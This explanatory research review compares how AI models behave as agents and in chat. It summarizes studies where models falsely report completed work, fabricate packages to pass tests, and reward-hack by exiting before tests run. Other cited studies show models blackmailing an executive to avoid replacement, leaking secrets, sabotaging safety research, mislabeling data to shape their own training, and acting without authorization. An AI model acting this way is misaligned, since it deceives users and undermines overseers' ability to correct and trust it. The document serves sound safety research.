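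Training rewards could produce this too. A grader that reads only the final message may score a confident report higher than one that admits a gap. Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI blamed false claims by an earlier model, o3, on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI then trained o3 on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models were still misleading in 93.6% of incomplete reviews. There was no version without the training to compare, so this result doesn't show that the training had no effect. Admitting that a task is impossible is also different from admitting to skipping part of a tedious one.

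Pressure makes false reports more common. *DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,532 pairs of agent tasks that differ only in whether they include an inducement to deceive, such as a threat of replacement or a reward. The relevant facts were in the context, so ignorance is an unlikely explanation for false reports. In long tasks, the inducement raised the share of runs that a judge model labelled deceptive from 1.5% to 47.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 58.3% to 83.3% for Claude Opus 5. The judge checked whether the agent had misrepresented the facts, so it may have counted careless reports as deceptive too.

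### Fabricated dependencies

Software often depends on packages from elsewhere, called dependencies. In *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, Matter (2026) gave agents projects with a dependency that they had no legitimate way to obtain. The agents could report the problem or create a fake package to make the tests pass. In an early experiment, an agent called SetupX used a fake in all 16 runs. With a rule against fakes, it still used one in 15 of 24 runs.

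The logs show that at least some of these agents understood the rule. One quoted it and wrote that it should report a failure, but then decided that making the package wasn't really "stubbing" (writing a stand-in). This was more than a simple mistake, but not necessarily a lie to the user. The experiment counted any run with passing tests as fabrication, even if the agent openly disclosed its fake package.

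Matter then tested a stronger combination: a direct prohibition, an instruction to stop and explain, and an option to end the run by escalating the problem. The escalation option was either text for the agent's software to interpret or a native tool call, which uses the model's built-in format for calling functions. The table shows how many runs out of 16 had a fake package for Qwen3.5-Plus in two existing agents.

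| Condition | Repo2Run | SetupX |
|---|---|---|
| No added measures | 15 | 15 |
| Escalation as a text action | 16 | 7 |
| Escalation and all other actions as native tool calls | 13 | 0 |
| Native tool calls, new prompt, no repeated reminder | 0 | not tested |

Native tool calls eliminated the remaining fabrication in SetupX but not in Repo2Run, where it stopped only after Matter replaced the prompt with one that put less weight on passing tests and removed a reminder to pass them that had followed every step. Matter made these two changes together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The SetupX result doesn't isolate the effect of the escalation format either, because every other action changed format at the same time.

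A plausible explanation for the SetupX result is that an agent used to making tool calls can stop more easily if stopping is also a tool call. That would fit the evidence that tool formats encourage models to act. But the experiment didn't test this explanation, and it used one model and two impossible projects.

### Agreement over long conversations and histories

Sycophancy is flattery or excessive agreement with a user. It can involve lying, if the model knows the user is wrong, but a model may also change its mind because it is unsure. Long contexts can make either response more likely by adding repeated pressure or personal information about the user.

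For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of chatbot use from 38 people, an average of 34,416 tokens each. They asked five models for personal advice with and without this history. A short profile drawn from the history increased agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33% for Claude Sonnet 4, but made no significant difference for GPT 5.1. For Llama 4 Scout, the full conversations increased agreement by 25%, and synthetic conversations unrelated to the user increased it by 15%.

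Agreement is a problem only when the user's claim is wrong or needs qualification, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) counted only inappropriate agreement in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. Across 14 models, a matching user profile placed just before the question raised the rate of such agreement by 6.97 percentage points. Conversations with a different simulated person also raised it, while long analytical text slightly lowered it. Personal content therefore seems to matter more than length. The score depends on whether the user's claim is valid, not on what the model knows, so it doesn't distinguish lying from error.

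#### Repeated pressure

More turns often make sycophancy worse. In *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), models gave in to users' medical claims in about 2% to 3% of single-turn tests and 6% to 9% of multi-turn tests. *FIGS* (2026) found 6% of sycophancy failures in the first of five replies and 31% in the last, where an even spread would have put 20% in each. Persona drift might contribute, but the later turns in *FIGS* also contained more pressure and personal disclosure.

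*Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested models on questions about images and found that multi-turn pressure increased sycophancy in the models' reasoning on one dataset but reduced it on the others.

In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, Jittham (2026) had six models judge whether 200 hotel reviews were genuine, then contradicted each answer. The models had no tools, despite the paper's title. Average accuracy fell from 60.4% to 54.2%, but the paper's separate counts of changed answers imply a fall of about 13 points, so the size of the effect is unclear. The models were also initially not much better than chance, and abandoning a weak guess isn't the same as lying.

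#### When agreement leads to action

When a model has tools, giving in to a user can damage work as well as lead the model to say something false. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) falsely blamed agents for a later problem after the work was already correct. The agents could find evidence supporting the work but couldn't check the fact that would show whether the accusation was true. The right response was to leave the work alone and ask for more information. Across 14 models, the highest rate of damage was 60.06% of runs.

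In one case, the accusation concerned a security certificate, and the agent removed the certificate's setting even though it recognized that this would disable secure connections. Stronger models often did damage after finding the evidence that supported the existing work, so a failure to find that evidence can't fully explain the damage.

Whether a model abstains can also depend on who gave the earlier answer. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) gave search agents an earlier answer and evidence that didn't settle the question. When the assistant had given the earlier answer confidently, Gemma's abstention rate fell by 31.9 percentage points. When a user insisted on the answer, gpt-oss's abstention rate rose by 41.3 points. That user also asked for confirmation, and "I can't confirm that" counted as abstention, so the increase may not reflect resistance to pressure.

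### Missing comparisons of training formats

Most of these studies tested finished models, so they can't show whether training on short chats caused the failures. The main exception is part of the work by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, which examines what training rewards. In three sets of human preference data, people favored the more agreeable answer by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, often when the user was right. The researchers then trained Llama 3.2 3B with an automated judge. Instructing the judge to emphasize values such as empathy produced 2.95 points more inappropriate agreement than instructing it to suppress them. The researchers had chosen values likely to have this effect, and they didn't compare chat with tool formats.

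A direct test would train two copies of one model to admit ignorance and failure. One copy would learn only from short questions, and the other would also learn from empty searches, broken tools and unfinished jobs. Both would get the same number of examples and the same reward for honesty. The second copy would also need examples of successful searches and finished jobs, or it might learn to report failure whenever it has tools. Researchers would check what each copy knew, then test both in chat and as agents. Anthropic has compared documents with chat for teaching a model about its own values, but that comparison doesn't show which format best teaches a model to report that it skipped a file.

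## Models that behave well in chat and badly as agents

In the refusal tests, a user asks for something harmful. An agent can also choose to do something harmful on its own while working on a harmless task. A short chat rarely reveals whether a model would do this, because the model can take few actions and usually has no goal that a harmful one would serve.

### The agentic misalignment evaluation

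In 2025, Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers for what it calls agentic misalignment, in which a model deliberately chooses a harmful act that nobody requested. The test, a honeypot evaluation, puts the model in a fictional scenario where it could reach its goal by doing something harmful, and records whether it does. Researchers have since used this test and variants to check whether changes in training improve how agents behave.

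The model plays Alex, an agent that oversees a company's email and can send messages without approval. In the main version, its system prompt tells it to serve American interests. The emails then reveal that the company is moving towards a global outlook, that an executive will replace Alex that day with a model that has the opposite goals, and that the executive is having an affair. The researchers wrote the emails so that blackmail seemed the only way to stop the replacement. For example, colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind, and the board could not be reached.

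In a second scenario, a competitor asks the agent for a military contractor's confidential blueprints. The table shows the percentage of runs in which eight of the models took the harmful action. Each figure is based on 100 runs.

| Model | Blackmail, with replacement and conflicting goals | Blackmail, with replacement only | Leaking blueprints, with conflicting goals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96 | 86 | 57 |
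| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96 | 73 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1 | 80 | 0 | 99 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79 | 66 | 73 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 15 | 0 | 6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 9 | 0 | 76 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 0 | 44 |

Good behavior in one scenario did not reliably predict good behavior in the other. Qwen3-235B rarely blackmailed anyone but leaked the blueprints in three-quarters of runs. When the researchers removed both the threat and the conflict, no model blackmailed anyone, and the only leak occurred in a single run of Llama 4 Maverick.

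The models often wrote in their reasoning that the act was unethical and then did it anyway, so a failure to recognize harm doesn't explain the results. Direct instructions not to use personal affairs as leverage or disclose confidential information helped only partly. With both motives present, the instructions cut Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate from 96% to 37% and its leaking rate from 96% to 75%.

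These rates don't estimate how often agents misbehave in ordinary work. Anthropic's researchers rewrote the scenarios until Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Claude Opus 4 misbehaved, and they deliberately made the models choose between causing harm and failing. They also didn't test the same dilemma in chat, so the evaluation can't show that the agent format caused the harm.

The models may also have noticed that the scenario was a test. When the researchers told Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was being tested, it said the situation was real in 21.4% of runs and blackmailed in 55.1% of those. It said it was in an evaluation in 64.8% of runs and blackmailed in 6.5% of those. Even if it had blackmailed in every remaining run, its overall rate would have been 30%, compared with 86% or more without the instruction. The instruction evidently changed the model's behaviour, so the answers don't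 show what it would have assumed otherwise.

### From cheating on code to wider misconduct

The blackmail test was run on finished models, so it couldn't show how training had shaped their behavior. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic produced misbehavior through training and then tried to remove it with more training.

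Their experiment starts with reward hacking, earning the reward for a task without doing the task properly. In reinforcement learning on code, software typically runs tests on the model's program and rewards the model if they pass. The model might hack this reward by writing a program that exits before any test runs, so that no test can fail. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) used this exploit in a later replication.

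*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) outlines the Anthropic team's method. The model first had to learn that such exploits existed. In one version of the experiment, the system prompt contained hints about them. In the other, the model learned about them through synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), which is further training on machine-written articles and stories that resemble pretraining text. After a short warm-up on coding transcripts, the model practised on exploitable coding tasks from Anthropic's real training and learned to cheat because cheating earned reward.

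The team then ran six evaluations of other kinds of misconduct, in which the model pretended to be aligned, cooperated with malicious actors and sabotaged work. Owain Evans, director of the research organization Truthful AI, described two cases on the 80,000 Hours podcast (Qureshi, 2026). When a user asked about its goals, the model reasoned that its real goal was to get as much reward as possible, then replied that its goal was to be helpful. It also tried to sabotage safety research while working in a real codebase through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

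Researchers call this spread from one narrow bad behaviour to many others emergent misalignment. One explanation is that models learn in pretraining to link cheating with bad character in general, so training a model to cheat also makes other behaviour of such a character more likely. Results from inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that the cheating is acceptable, support this explanation. The model still learns to cheat, but the cheating no longer implies bad intentions. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that this technique reduced emergent misalignment in the Anthropic experiment by 75% to 90%.

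### What chat-based RLHF left behind

MacDiarmid and colleagues also took models that had learned to cheat and gave them RLHF safety training on chat-like prompts. In Dubiński and colleagues' account of the experiment, misalignment fell to zero on chat-like evaluations, but up to 70% of it remained on agent tasks.

The 70% is the share of the earlier misconduct that survived, not the share of runs that went wrong. If $m_0$ is the rate on an agent evaluation before RLHF and $m_1$ the rate afterwards, the result is

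$$\frac{m_1}{m_0}\le 0.7.$$

A model that misbehaved in 40% of runs before RLHF would therefore misbehave in at most 28% afterwards. That upper limit is for the worst case, so misconduct fell further on other evaluations.

This is better evidence about the effect of format than the blackmail rates are, because it compares the results of the same training on two kinds of test. But the tests differ in subject and stakes as well as format, since chat tests mostly elicit opinions or advice, while agent tests give the model an opportunity to act.

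Two of the general explanations for a safety gap fit the result. The RLHF prompts may not have covered agent work, which would have left the model's earlier habits in place there. Or the model may have learned to treat the chat format as a cue for good behaviour. Both explanations predict that a wider range of prompts should help, and Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, list three measures that worked in the Anthropic study: "diverse RLHF safety training", inoculation prompting, and preventing the cheating.

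If more varied training prompts resemble the agent evaluations, good results on those evaluations are hard to interpret. Chat-based RLHF had already produced perfect scores on tests that resembled its training prompts, while the misconduct persisted in other contexts. A stricter experiment would exclude whole types of agent work from training and then test the model on them.

#### Why a split is harder to detect

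A model that misbehaves everywhere will probably fail an ordinary chat test, and its developer will investigate. If the misconduct appears only in agent work, the same test gives false reassurance. When $n$ independent runs contain no failure, the true failure rate is, with 95% confidence, below about

$$\frac{3}{n}.$$

A thousand chats without a failure imply a failure rate below 0.3% in chats of that kind. They put no limit on the failure rate when the model is deleting files or reading a company's email. Chat-based training can make the problem worse by removing the bad chat answers that would have warned the developer.

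Standard benchmarks can also miss differences between models. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026), the scores of several fine-tuned models dropped by similar amounts on four standard benchmarks, including tests of truthfulness and toxicity, but the models differed clearly in agentic misalignment.

In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tried to improve the character of gpt-oss-20b by teaching it a written constitution that included a rule against gaming evaluations. The trained models cheated less than the original on single-turn text tasks, but about as often on a set of agentic coding tasks that can be passed only by cheating. Two of the three trained versions were also somewhat more likely than the original to take harmful actions in the agentic misalignment evaluation. After further training that rewarded cheating on code, the models cheated more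 on code but still less than the original on the text tasks.

### Replications with open models

Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the Anthropic experiment with two Olmo 3 models and two GPT-OSS models. All four learned to cheat under most training settings when the prompt contained hints, but only the Olmo models did with SDF alone. The table shows misconduct rates, in percent, for two training runs of each Olmo model after SDF.

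| Model and run | Open-ended chat questions | Questions about alignment | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 2.5 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 65.0 |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 3.5 | 7.5 | 10.0 | 39.0 |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 2.1 | 1.5 | 9.0 | 25.0 |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 2.7 | 1.5 | 15.0 | 15.0 |

In the last two tests, the model works as an agent. It can blackmail someone to block a planned system for monitoring its thinking, or fabricate a legal violation by a colleague so that the company expands the AI's role. Misconduct was usually more common in these tests than in the two sets of questions, even though the models had not gone through chat-based RLHF after learning to cheat.

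The first Olmo 7B run had an overall score of 12.8%, averaged across six evaluations. The four rates in the table add up to 77, which divided by six is 12.8, so the other two evaluations contributed almost nothing. Framing a colleague accounted for 84% of the total. The effect was much narrower than the one Anthropic reported.

It is also unclear how much of the misconduct came from the cheating. Golechha and colleagues trained comparison models in the same way but fixed the flaws in the coding tasks. The 7B comparison model also drifted slightly towards misconduct, so the increase at that size is less certain. SDF raised misconduct in Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS-120B before they had practised any cheating, which did not happen in the Anthropic study.

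Yudelson and Ivanov found even less spread from cheating to wider misconduct. They trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B on a wide variety of flawed coding tasks and gave them no documents or hints about exploits. Both learned to cheat and also cheated on some new tasks. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning, and it sometimes replaced a program needed for the tests with one that always reported success. But misconduct scores on the six Anthropic evaluations stayed near zero, except on one that Kimi sometimes failed even before the training. Telling the models during training that cheating was evil didn't cause wider misconduct either.

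Supervised training on insecure code did produce emergent misalignment in the two models. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that SDF may teach a model to see cheating as a single trait of a bad character, while practice on varied tasks teaches it separate tricks. They also acknowledge that their training may have been too weak.

Jose and Stastny, however, found clear emergent misalignment in Llama-3.3-70B without SDF. They used 103 coding problems and described the exploits in the system prompt. In all five runs that learned to cheat, the model scored between 0.25 and 0.36 on a combined scale of misconduct. Inoculation prompting kept scores close to those of models that never learned to cheat.

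The researchers then tried to give the model the same reassurance in advance, using about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. The model approved of cheating when asked, even when challenged, but became more misaligned after it learned to cheat, with scores of 0.37 to 0.55. Its answers about cheating were therefore a poor guide to how later training would affect it.

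These studies make it plausible that cheating can spread into wider misconduct, but not that it usually does. Whether it spreads depends on the model and probably on how the model learns about the exploits. None of the three replications added chat-based RLHF after the cheating, so the evidence that such training fixes behavior in chat but only partly in agent work still comes only from Anthropic's own models.

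### Misalignment that returns with a cue

Dubiński, Evans and colleagues tested whether training that seems to remove emergent misalignment actually does. They fine-tuned models on harmful examples combined with harmless data or an innocent explanation, then asked the models general questions with and without a cue from the harmful examples. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers.

| Model and training | Cue in the test | Without cue | With cue |
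|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, recipes of which 20% were poisonous fish dishes | A fishing trip instead of a road trip | 0 | 8.7 |
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary chat | Answer written as a Python string | below 0.4 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o, insecure code followed by 10,000 chat examples | Answer written as a Python string | near 0 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | Request described as class material | near 0 | 7.1 |

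The fish result comes from one question, in which a user feels bored on the trip. The other rows are averages over eight questions. No user asks for poison or insecure code, so the cue brought back broad misconduct, not just the behaviour in the training data.

One way to describe this is to split the probability of a misaligned answer to a prompt $x$ into two parts:

$$P(\text{misaligned}\mid x)=u+c\cdot\mathbf{1}[x\text{ contains the cue}].$$

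Here $u$ is the misconduct that appears with or without the cue, $c$ is the extra misconduct that the cue triggers, and the last factor is 1 when the cue is present and 0 otherwise. Ordinary tests measure only $u$. In the mixture of code and chat, $u$ was close to zero and $c$ was about 22 percentage points.

The Python cue is the most relevant to agents because it concerns the form of the answer, and agents constantly write code and structured output. A model that has learned to cheat in coding tasks may treat the agent format as a similar cue, which would explain the result after chat-based RLHF. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) similarly found that emergent misalignment was usually strongest when the test used the same kind of task as the training, such as tutoring or critique, and that the subject area mattered less.

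However, the experiment closest to Anthropic's gave the weakest result. When chat training followed training on insecure code, the misalignment rate was only 0.41% even with the cue, and most of that came from two of the eight questions. These were small supervised experiments without agent tasks, so they show that misconduct can stay hidden until a cue appears, but they don't explain why so much misconduct remained in Anthropic's agents.

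Inoculation prompts can become cues for misaligned behavior. After GPT-4.1 was trained on wrong trivia answers under a prompt that asked for them, 21.6% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned when the same prompt was used. The rate was 11.6% when GPT-4.1 had generated the wrong answers itself, which is closer to how reinforcement learning works. Including the reasoning behind the wrong answers in the training examples also helped, lowering DeepSeek-V3.1's rate under the training prompt from 6.3% to 3.1%. These differences may partly explain why inoculation worked better for Anthropic, whose models reasoned throughout training and learned from their own attempts.

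Testers who don't know what was in the training data will struggle to guess the cues. In another experiment, even a system prompt that meant the opposite of the inoculation prompt brought back the unwanted behaviour.

### New failures in summer 2026

In July 2026, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues published *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, a follow-up to the blackmail study. They tested 14 models: Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, 3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4, and Kimi K2.6. They did not run every test on every model. They searched simulated workplaces for serious failures and found four new kinds.

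In the first scenario, an agent at an AI company objects to an experiment on another model's ability to describe its inner states. In the clearest case, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly replaced the data for the experiment with zeros and reported a successful run. It admitted the change only when asked directly. In the second, a company founder asks an agent to help hide a suspicious $35,000 payment from investors. In the third, an agent finds evidence that its company is about to publish a misleading safety result, and managers tell it to drop the matter. After the company published the result, Claude Opus 4.5 helped a hesitant employee raise the issue with outsiders.

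The table shows the number of runs out of 20 in which six of the models took each kind of action.

| Model | Secret sabotage | Open but unauthorized interference | Altering company records to hide fraud | Leaking information directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 7 | 13 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0 | 8 | 20 | 1 |
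| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | 10 | 17 | 0 |

A model that alters the records has failed to refuse a user, while the other columns cover actions the model takes on its own initiative. These two problems can lead to opposite actions. In some runs of the fraud scenario, GPT-5.5 helped the founder, and in others it warned the investors from his laptop without permission. Lynch and colleagues argue that it should have declined to help and done nothing more.

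Twenty runs are too few to rank models precisely. A model with no failures in 20 runs could still have a true failure rate of up to about 16%. The researchers also refined each scenario against particular models, so a model may look safe partly because nobody searched as hard for its weaknesses.

The fourth failure can occur without tools. Models read a transcript in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and had to label whether Sonnet had complied. The correct label was "non-compliant", but the prompt said that developers would use "non-compliant" labels to train future models not to refuse. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of cases. When the prompt said instead that developers would use "compliant" labels this way, the rate dropped to 3.3%. When given an explicit option to decline, Opus 4.8 still mislabeled 16.7% of cases.

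GPT-5.5 mislabeled 11.1% in the original version, but the comparison between companies isn't fair because the researchers had chosen refusals that Claude models tend to treat as morally important. The change within Opus 4.8 is more informative because it shows that a model can act on its own aims in a single short exchange if its answer can advance them. Short tests can therefore reveal some of this misconduct if they give the model an outcome to influence.

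Awareness of being tested remains a problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned that the sabotage scenario might be a test in 12 of its 20 runs, more often than any other model. It secretly sabotaged the work in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, so awareness made no clear difference. It mattered more in the original blackmail scenario, where Anthropic has reported that its newer models behave much better after changes to their training. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never blackmailed anyone there under normal conditions, but did so in about 7% of runs when researchers suppressed its internal representations of being in a test.

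## Anthropic's experiments on the format and content of safety data

Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in 96% of runs of the main agentic misalignment scenario. No Claude model from Haiku 4.5 onwards has chosen it in that test, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a summary for general readers. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe the experiments behind the change in full in *Teaching Claude Why*.

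In most of the experiments, Anthropic further trained Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5 or the base model of one of them (the model after pretraining alone). Anthropic had pretrained both models before it published the blackmail scenario, so their pretraining data could not have included it. The main score is the average rate of misconduct across three honeypot evaluations, in which the model can blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

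### Why Claude 4 misbehaved

Kutasov and colleagues started with three hypotheses about the cause of the misconduct. The training meant to make Claude 4 helpful, honest and harmless might have accidentally rewarded it. Training for other purposes, such as coding, might have produced it as a side effect. Or the safety training might have had a gap, so that the model fell back on its pretraining prior in these scenarios.

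Anthropic's researchers now think the gap between chat-based safety training and agentic use is largely responsible for Claude 4's behavior in the blackmail scenario. The vast majority of the model's alignment data was ordinary chat RLHF without any agentic tool use. They think the model treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and continued it the way such stories tend to go, with an AI that behaves badly.

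One experiment tested this idea by changing the AI's name. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Sonnet 4 behaved much better when the prompt called it Claude than when it was given other names picked at random. The safety training seems to be partly tied to the Claude character, so it has less effect when the model plays someone else. But the model still misbehaved fairly often under the name Claude, so stepping out of character can't be the whole explanation.

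Anthropic also ran a smaller version of its post-training, focused on alignment data, on a Haiku-sized model. Misconduct fell only slightly and stopped falling early in the run, so this training evidently didn't cause the misconduct.

The other evidence is less direct. Better safety examples and documents designed to shift the pretraining prior both reduced misconduct, but this doesn't establish the cause, since good examples might also counteract a bad reward. Kutasov and colleagues also report that alignment kept improving during reinforcement learning, even in a model without the new data, which they take as evidence against the first two hypotheses. However, that run used only environments that train harmlessness. It is evidence against the idea that safety training rewarded the misconduct, but it is barely relevant to whether training for other skills did. MacDiarmid and colleagues had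 already found that cheating learned on Anthropic's own coding tasks can spread into sabotage and deception.

There is therefore good evidence for a gap, but only weak evidence that nothing else contributed. It is also unclear what was missing, because Claude 4's chat data lacked tools but probably also had few cases in which the AI has a goal and a harmful way to reach it.

### Training on near-copies of the test

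The researchers first tried training on scenarios much like the test. They used Claude to write tens of thousands of cases in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as sabotaging a competing AI. The model responded to each one, and a judge model kept only the responses that did not take the unethical option. Training on about 10,000 of these transcripts, or 30 million tokens, cut misconduct only from 22% to 15%. Filtering with the preference model from Anthropic's RLHF worked even less well, and Kutasov and colleagues think the preference model judged conduct poorly in this setting.

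A simple calculation suggests one reason for the small effect. The model wrote the responses itself, so most of the text was already what it would have written. Let $p$ be the model's distribution over responses, and suppose it misbehaved in 22% of the training scenarios, as it did in the test. Keeping only the good responses changes the distribution by

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid\text{good})\,\|\,p\big)=-\log(1-0.22)\approx 0.25$$

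per transcript, where KL is the same measure of difference as in the RLHF formula. That is a very small change to learn from a transcript of about 3,000 tokens.

The researchers then improved the responses by adding instructions to the system prompt the model saw while writing them, for example to work transparently, respect established rules and leave final decisions to humans. They deleted these instructions before training. In one response written without the instructions, an AI that assesses ship repairs briefly declines to sabotage a rival system. In one written with them, an AI tempted to falsify performance data goes through its obligations one by one and plans to object openly to the unfair comparison.

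The best set of instructions reduced misconduct to about 3%, and increasing the data to about 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1%. The model's private reasoning was switched off, so the explanations were part of the visible responses. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. That may be right, but the new responses also differed from the model's usual writing in many more places, which gave the model more to learn.

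More seriously, training on near-copies did not reduce misconduct on a broader automated assessment, in which other models search for many kinds of bad behaviour. Anthropic used such data to train only two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. In situations unlike those in its training data, Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Haiku 4.5's perfect score on the blackmail test is therefore weak evidence that it behaves better in general.

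### Advice to people facing a dilemma

The most efficient dataset contained only chat. In each conversation, a user asked the model for advice about a dilemma in which the user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight. In the honeypot tests, the AI itself faces the dilemma and has to act.

In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how much of the network automatic defences should be able to affect without human approval. Attacks are getting faster, but an earlier automatic response had cut off power to 47,000 customers. The model declines to pick a number and suggests allowing quick automatic action when the effects are small and reversible, speeding up human approval, and keeping people in charge of anything that could seriously disrupt supply.

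The responses follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written description of how the model should think and behave. The researchers built the dataset in six steps:

1. They divided the constitution into smaller sections.
2. Claude invented difficult situations with moderately high stakes.
3. Claude Sonnet 4 drafted the prompts. The researchers did not use Claude Opus 4 because it was more prone to agentic misalignment.
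4. Claude reviewed each prompt and made it more realistic, for instance by removing background that a real user would leave out.
5. The model answered with an instruction to follow the constitution.
6. Claude compared the whole conversation with the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit it better.

Training on 3 million tokens of this data matched the result from 85 million tokens of near-copies. Leaving out step 4 raised misconduct to 2%, an increase within the margin of error, while leaving out step 6 raised it to 19%. Kutasov and colleagues call the latter a 19-fold difference, so the full dataset must have produced a rate of about 1%, although their introduction gives it as zero.

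| Training data | Tokens (millions) | Source of the responses | Misconduct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Claude Sonnet 4) | 0 | none | 22 |
| Near-copies | 30 | The model's own, filtered | 15 |
| Near-copies | 30 | Extra instructions | 3 |
| Near-copies | 85 | Extra instructions | 1 |
| Advice | about 3 | Extra instructions | 19 |
| Advice | 3 | Extra instructions, then a rewrite | 1 |

The 28-fold reduction in data came from combining a new kind of conversation with a rewriting step. With extra instructions alone, the advice data did much worse than the near-copies, though it was only a tenth the size. The full study doesn't describe near-copies with rewritten answers, so a small, carefully rewritten set of them might have worked just as well.

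The model trained on the advice data also had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on the broader assessment. That result matters more than the blackmail rate because the assessment covers a wider range of situations. But the advice data posed much the same moral problem as the honeypots, although the format and the person facing the choice were different. Before generating the data, the researchers told Claude that they were worried about models taking extreme action to advance their own interests, and asked it for relevant principles.

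#### Values or just better writing

To find out whether the ethical content matters, researchers need a second dataset with the same format and quality but no ethics. Lowet, an Anthropic fellow, and Kurzeja, an independent researcher, made one for *Constitutional adapters* (2026). They used Claude Opus 5 to write about 18,000 advice conversations and stories based on Claude's constitution, then used almost the same process to write a matching set based on a handbook about careful work that said nothing about values.

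They trained an adapter, a small set of added weights, on each dataset and subtracted one from the other. If $W$ is a matrix of the original model's weights, the result is

$$W' = W+\alpha\,(\Delta W_{\text{constitution}}-\Delta W_{\text{control}}),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The subtraction removes changes that both datasets cause, such as those due to writing style.

In the main tests, on the small open model Qwen3.5-4B, training on the constitution data made the model more resistant to attacks, while training on the control data made it less resistant. The adapters trained on the constitution almost eliminated leaks in an agentic misalignment test, with or without the subtraction. They also kept working after long unrelated text, whereas a safety instruction in the system prompt lost its effect. These results suggest that the values in the data matter, and that training can make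 those values depend less on where an instruction appears in the context.

However, at normal strength, the combined adapters raised refusals of harmless requests by 10 to 18 percentage points and lowered scores for coding and tool use. The effects in three other model families were somewhat smaller and more variable.

Khursheed and colleagues found less support for the idea that reasons are important. They trained gpt-oss-20b on three constitutions that contained the same five rules. One gave no reasons, one said the rules applied because the constitution assigned them, and one derived the rules from a commitment to American interests. The resulting models differed little in misconduct or honesty. But the study is not a close test of Anthropic's claim, because it trained only one model per constitution, and because avoiding harm to help America's lead in AI is an odd reason, quite unlike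 weighing the effects on the people involved.

### Tool definitions that the model doesn't need

Kutasov and colleagues tested format more directly in reinforcement learning, starting from Sonnet 4's base model after some supervised training. In the ordinary environments, a user made a harmful request or tried to get around the model's refusals, with a simple system prompt or none. In the new versions, they kept the user's message but added tool definitions and more varied system prompts, some of which described a situation where helping might seem acceptable.

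The model's scores on the honeypot evaluations improved faster when the training included these environments, even though the model never needed the tools and was always talking to a person.

The study is inconsistent about the size of this effect. Its introduction says the training "substantially reduced agentic misalignment", but the results section describes a "small but significant improvement" in how quickly the model got better. Anthropic's summary uses the more modest wording, which fits the experiment better. Faster improvement does not necessarily lead to a better final result, because the ordinary training might catch up if it continued longer.

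The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the tools, because the system prompts changed at the same time. A better design would test each request with neither change, with only the tools, with only the new system prompts, and with both. Kutasov and colleagues also don't report over-refusal rates, which matter because a model could learn to refuse whenever tools are present if tool definitions appear mostly alongside harmful requests.

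### Chat training that carries over to agents

The chat advice data almost eliminated misconduct in the honeypots, while adding tool definitions had only a small effect. These findings seem to conflict with the explanation that Claude 4 misbehaved because its safety data had no tools. If that were the cause, chat advice shouldn't have fixed the problem.

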